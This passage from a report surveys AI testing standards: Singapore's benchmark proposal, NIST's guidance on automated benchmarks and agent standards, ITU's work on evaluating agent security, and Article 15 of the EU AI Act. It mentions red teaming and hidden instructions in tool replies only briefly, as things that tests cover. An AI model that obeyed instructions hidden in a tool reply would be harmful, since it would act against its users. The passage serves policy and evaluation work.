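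Part 8 of the testing series is the most relevant to language models. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed it and that the committee considered it at a meeting there in April. It would standardise benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Its title limits it to "prompt-based text-to-text systems", which suggests that it covers a prompt and a reply but not tool calls.

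NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks comes closer to addressing what tests can cover. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the guidance, published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The guidance recommends benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and rates them as less effective for tasks that are subjective, dynamic or have a human in the loop. The booking change is verifiable, but it is also dynamic and has a human in the loop, so it only partly fits the recommendation.

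Standards work that does name agents has mostly concerned security. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists three priorities: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) started a project on security evaluation methods for AI agents in December 2025. It notified ISO/IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, among others, in *LS/o on initiation of new work item of XSTR.sem-AIA* (2025). Security tests would cover hidden instructions in a tool reply, but not an honest customer's vague request. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* found no clear international consensus on what "AI agent" means for standards, which makes it hard to write a test for one.

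Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article does not specify a robustness test, a failure rate or a number of runs.
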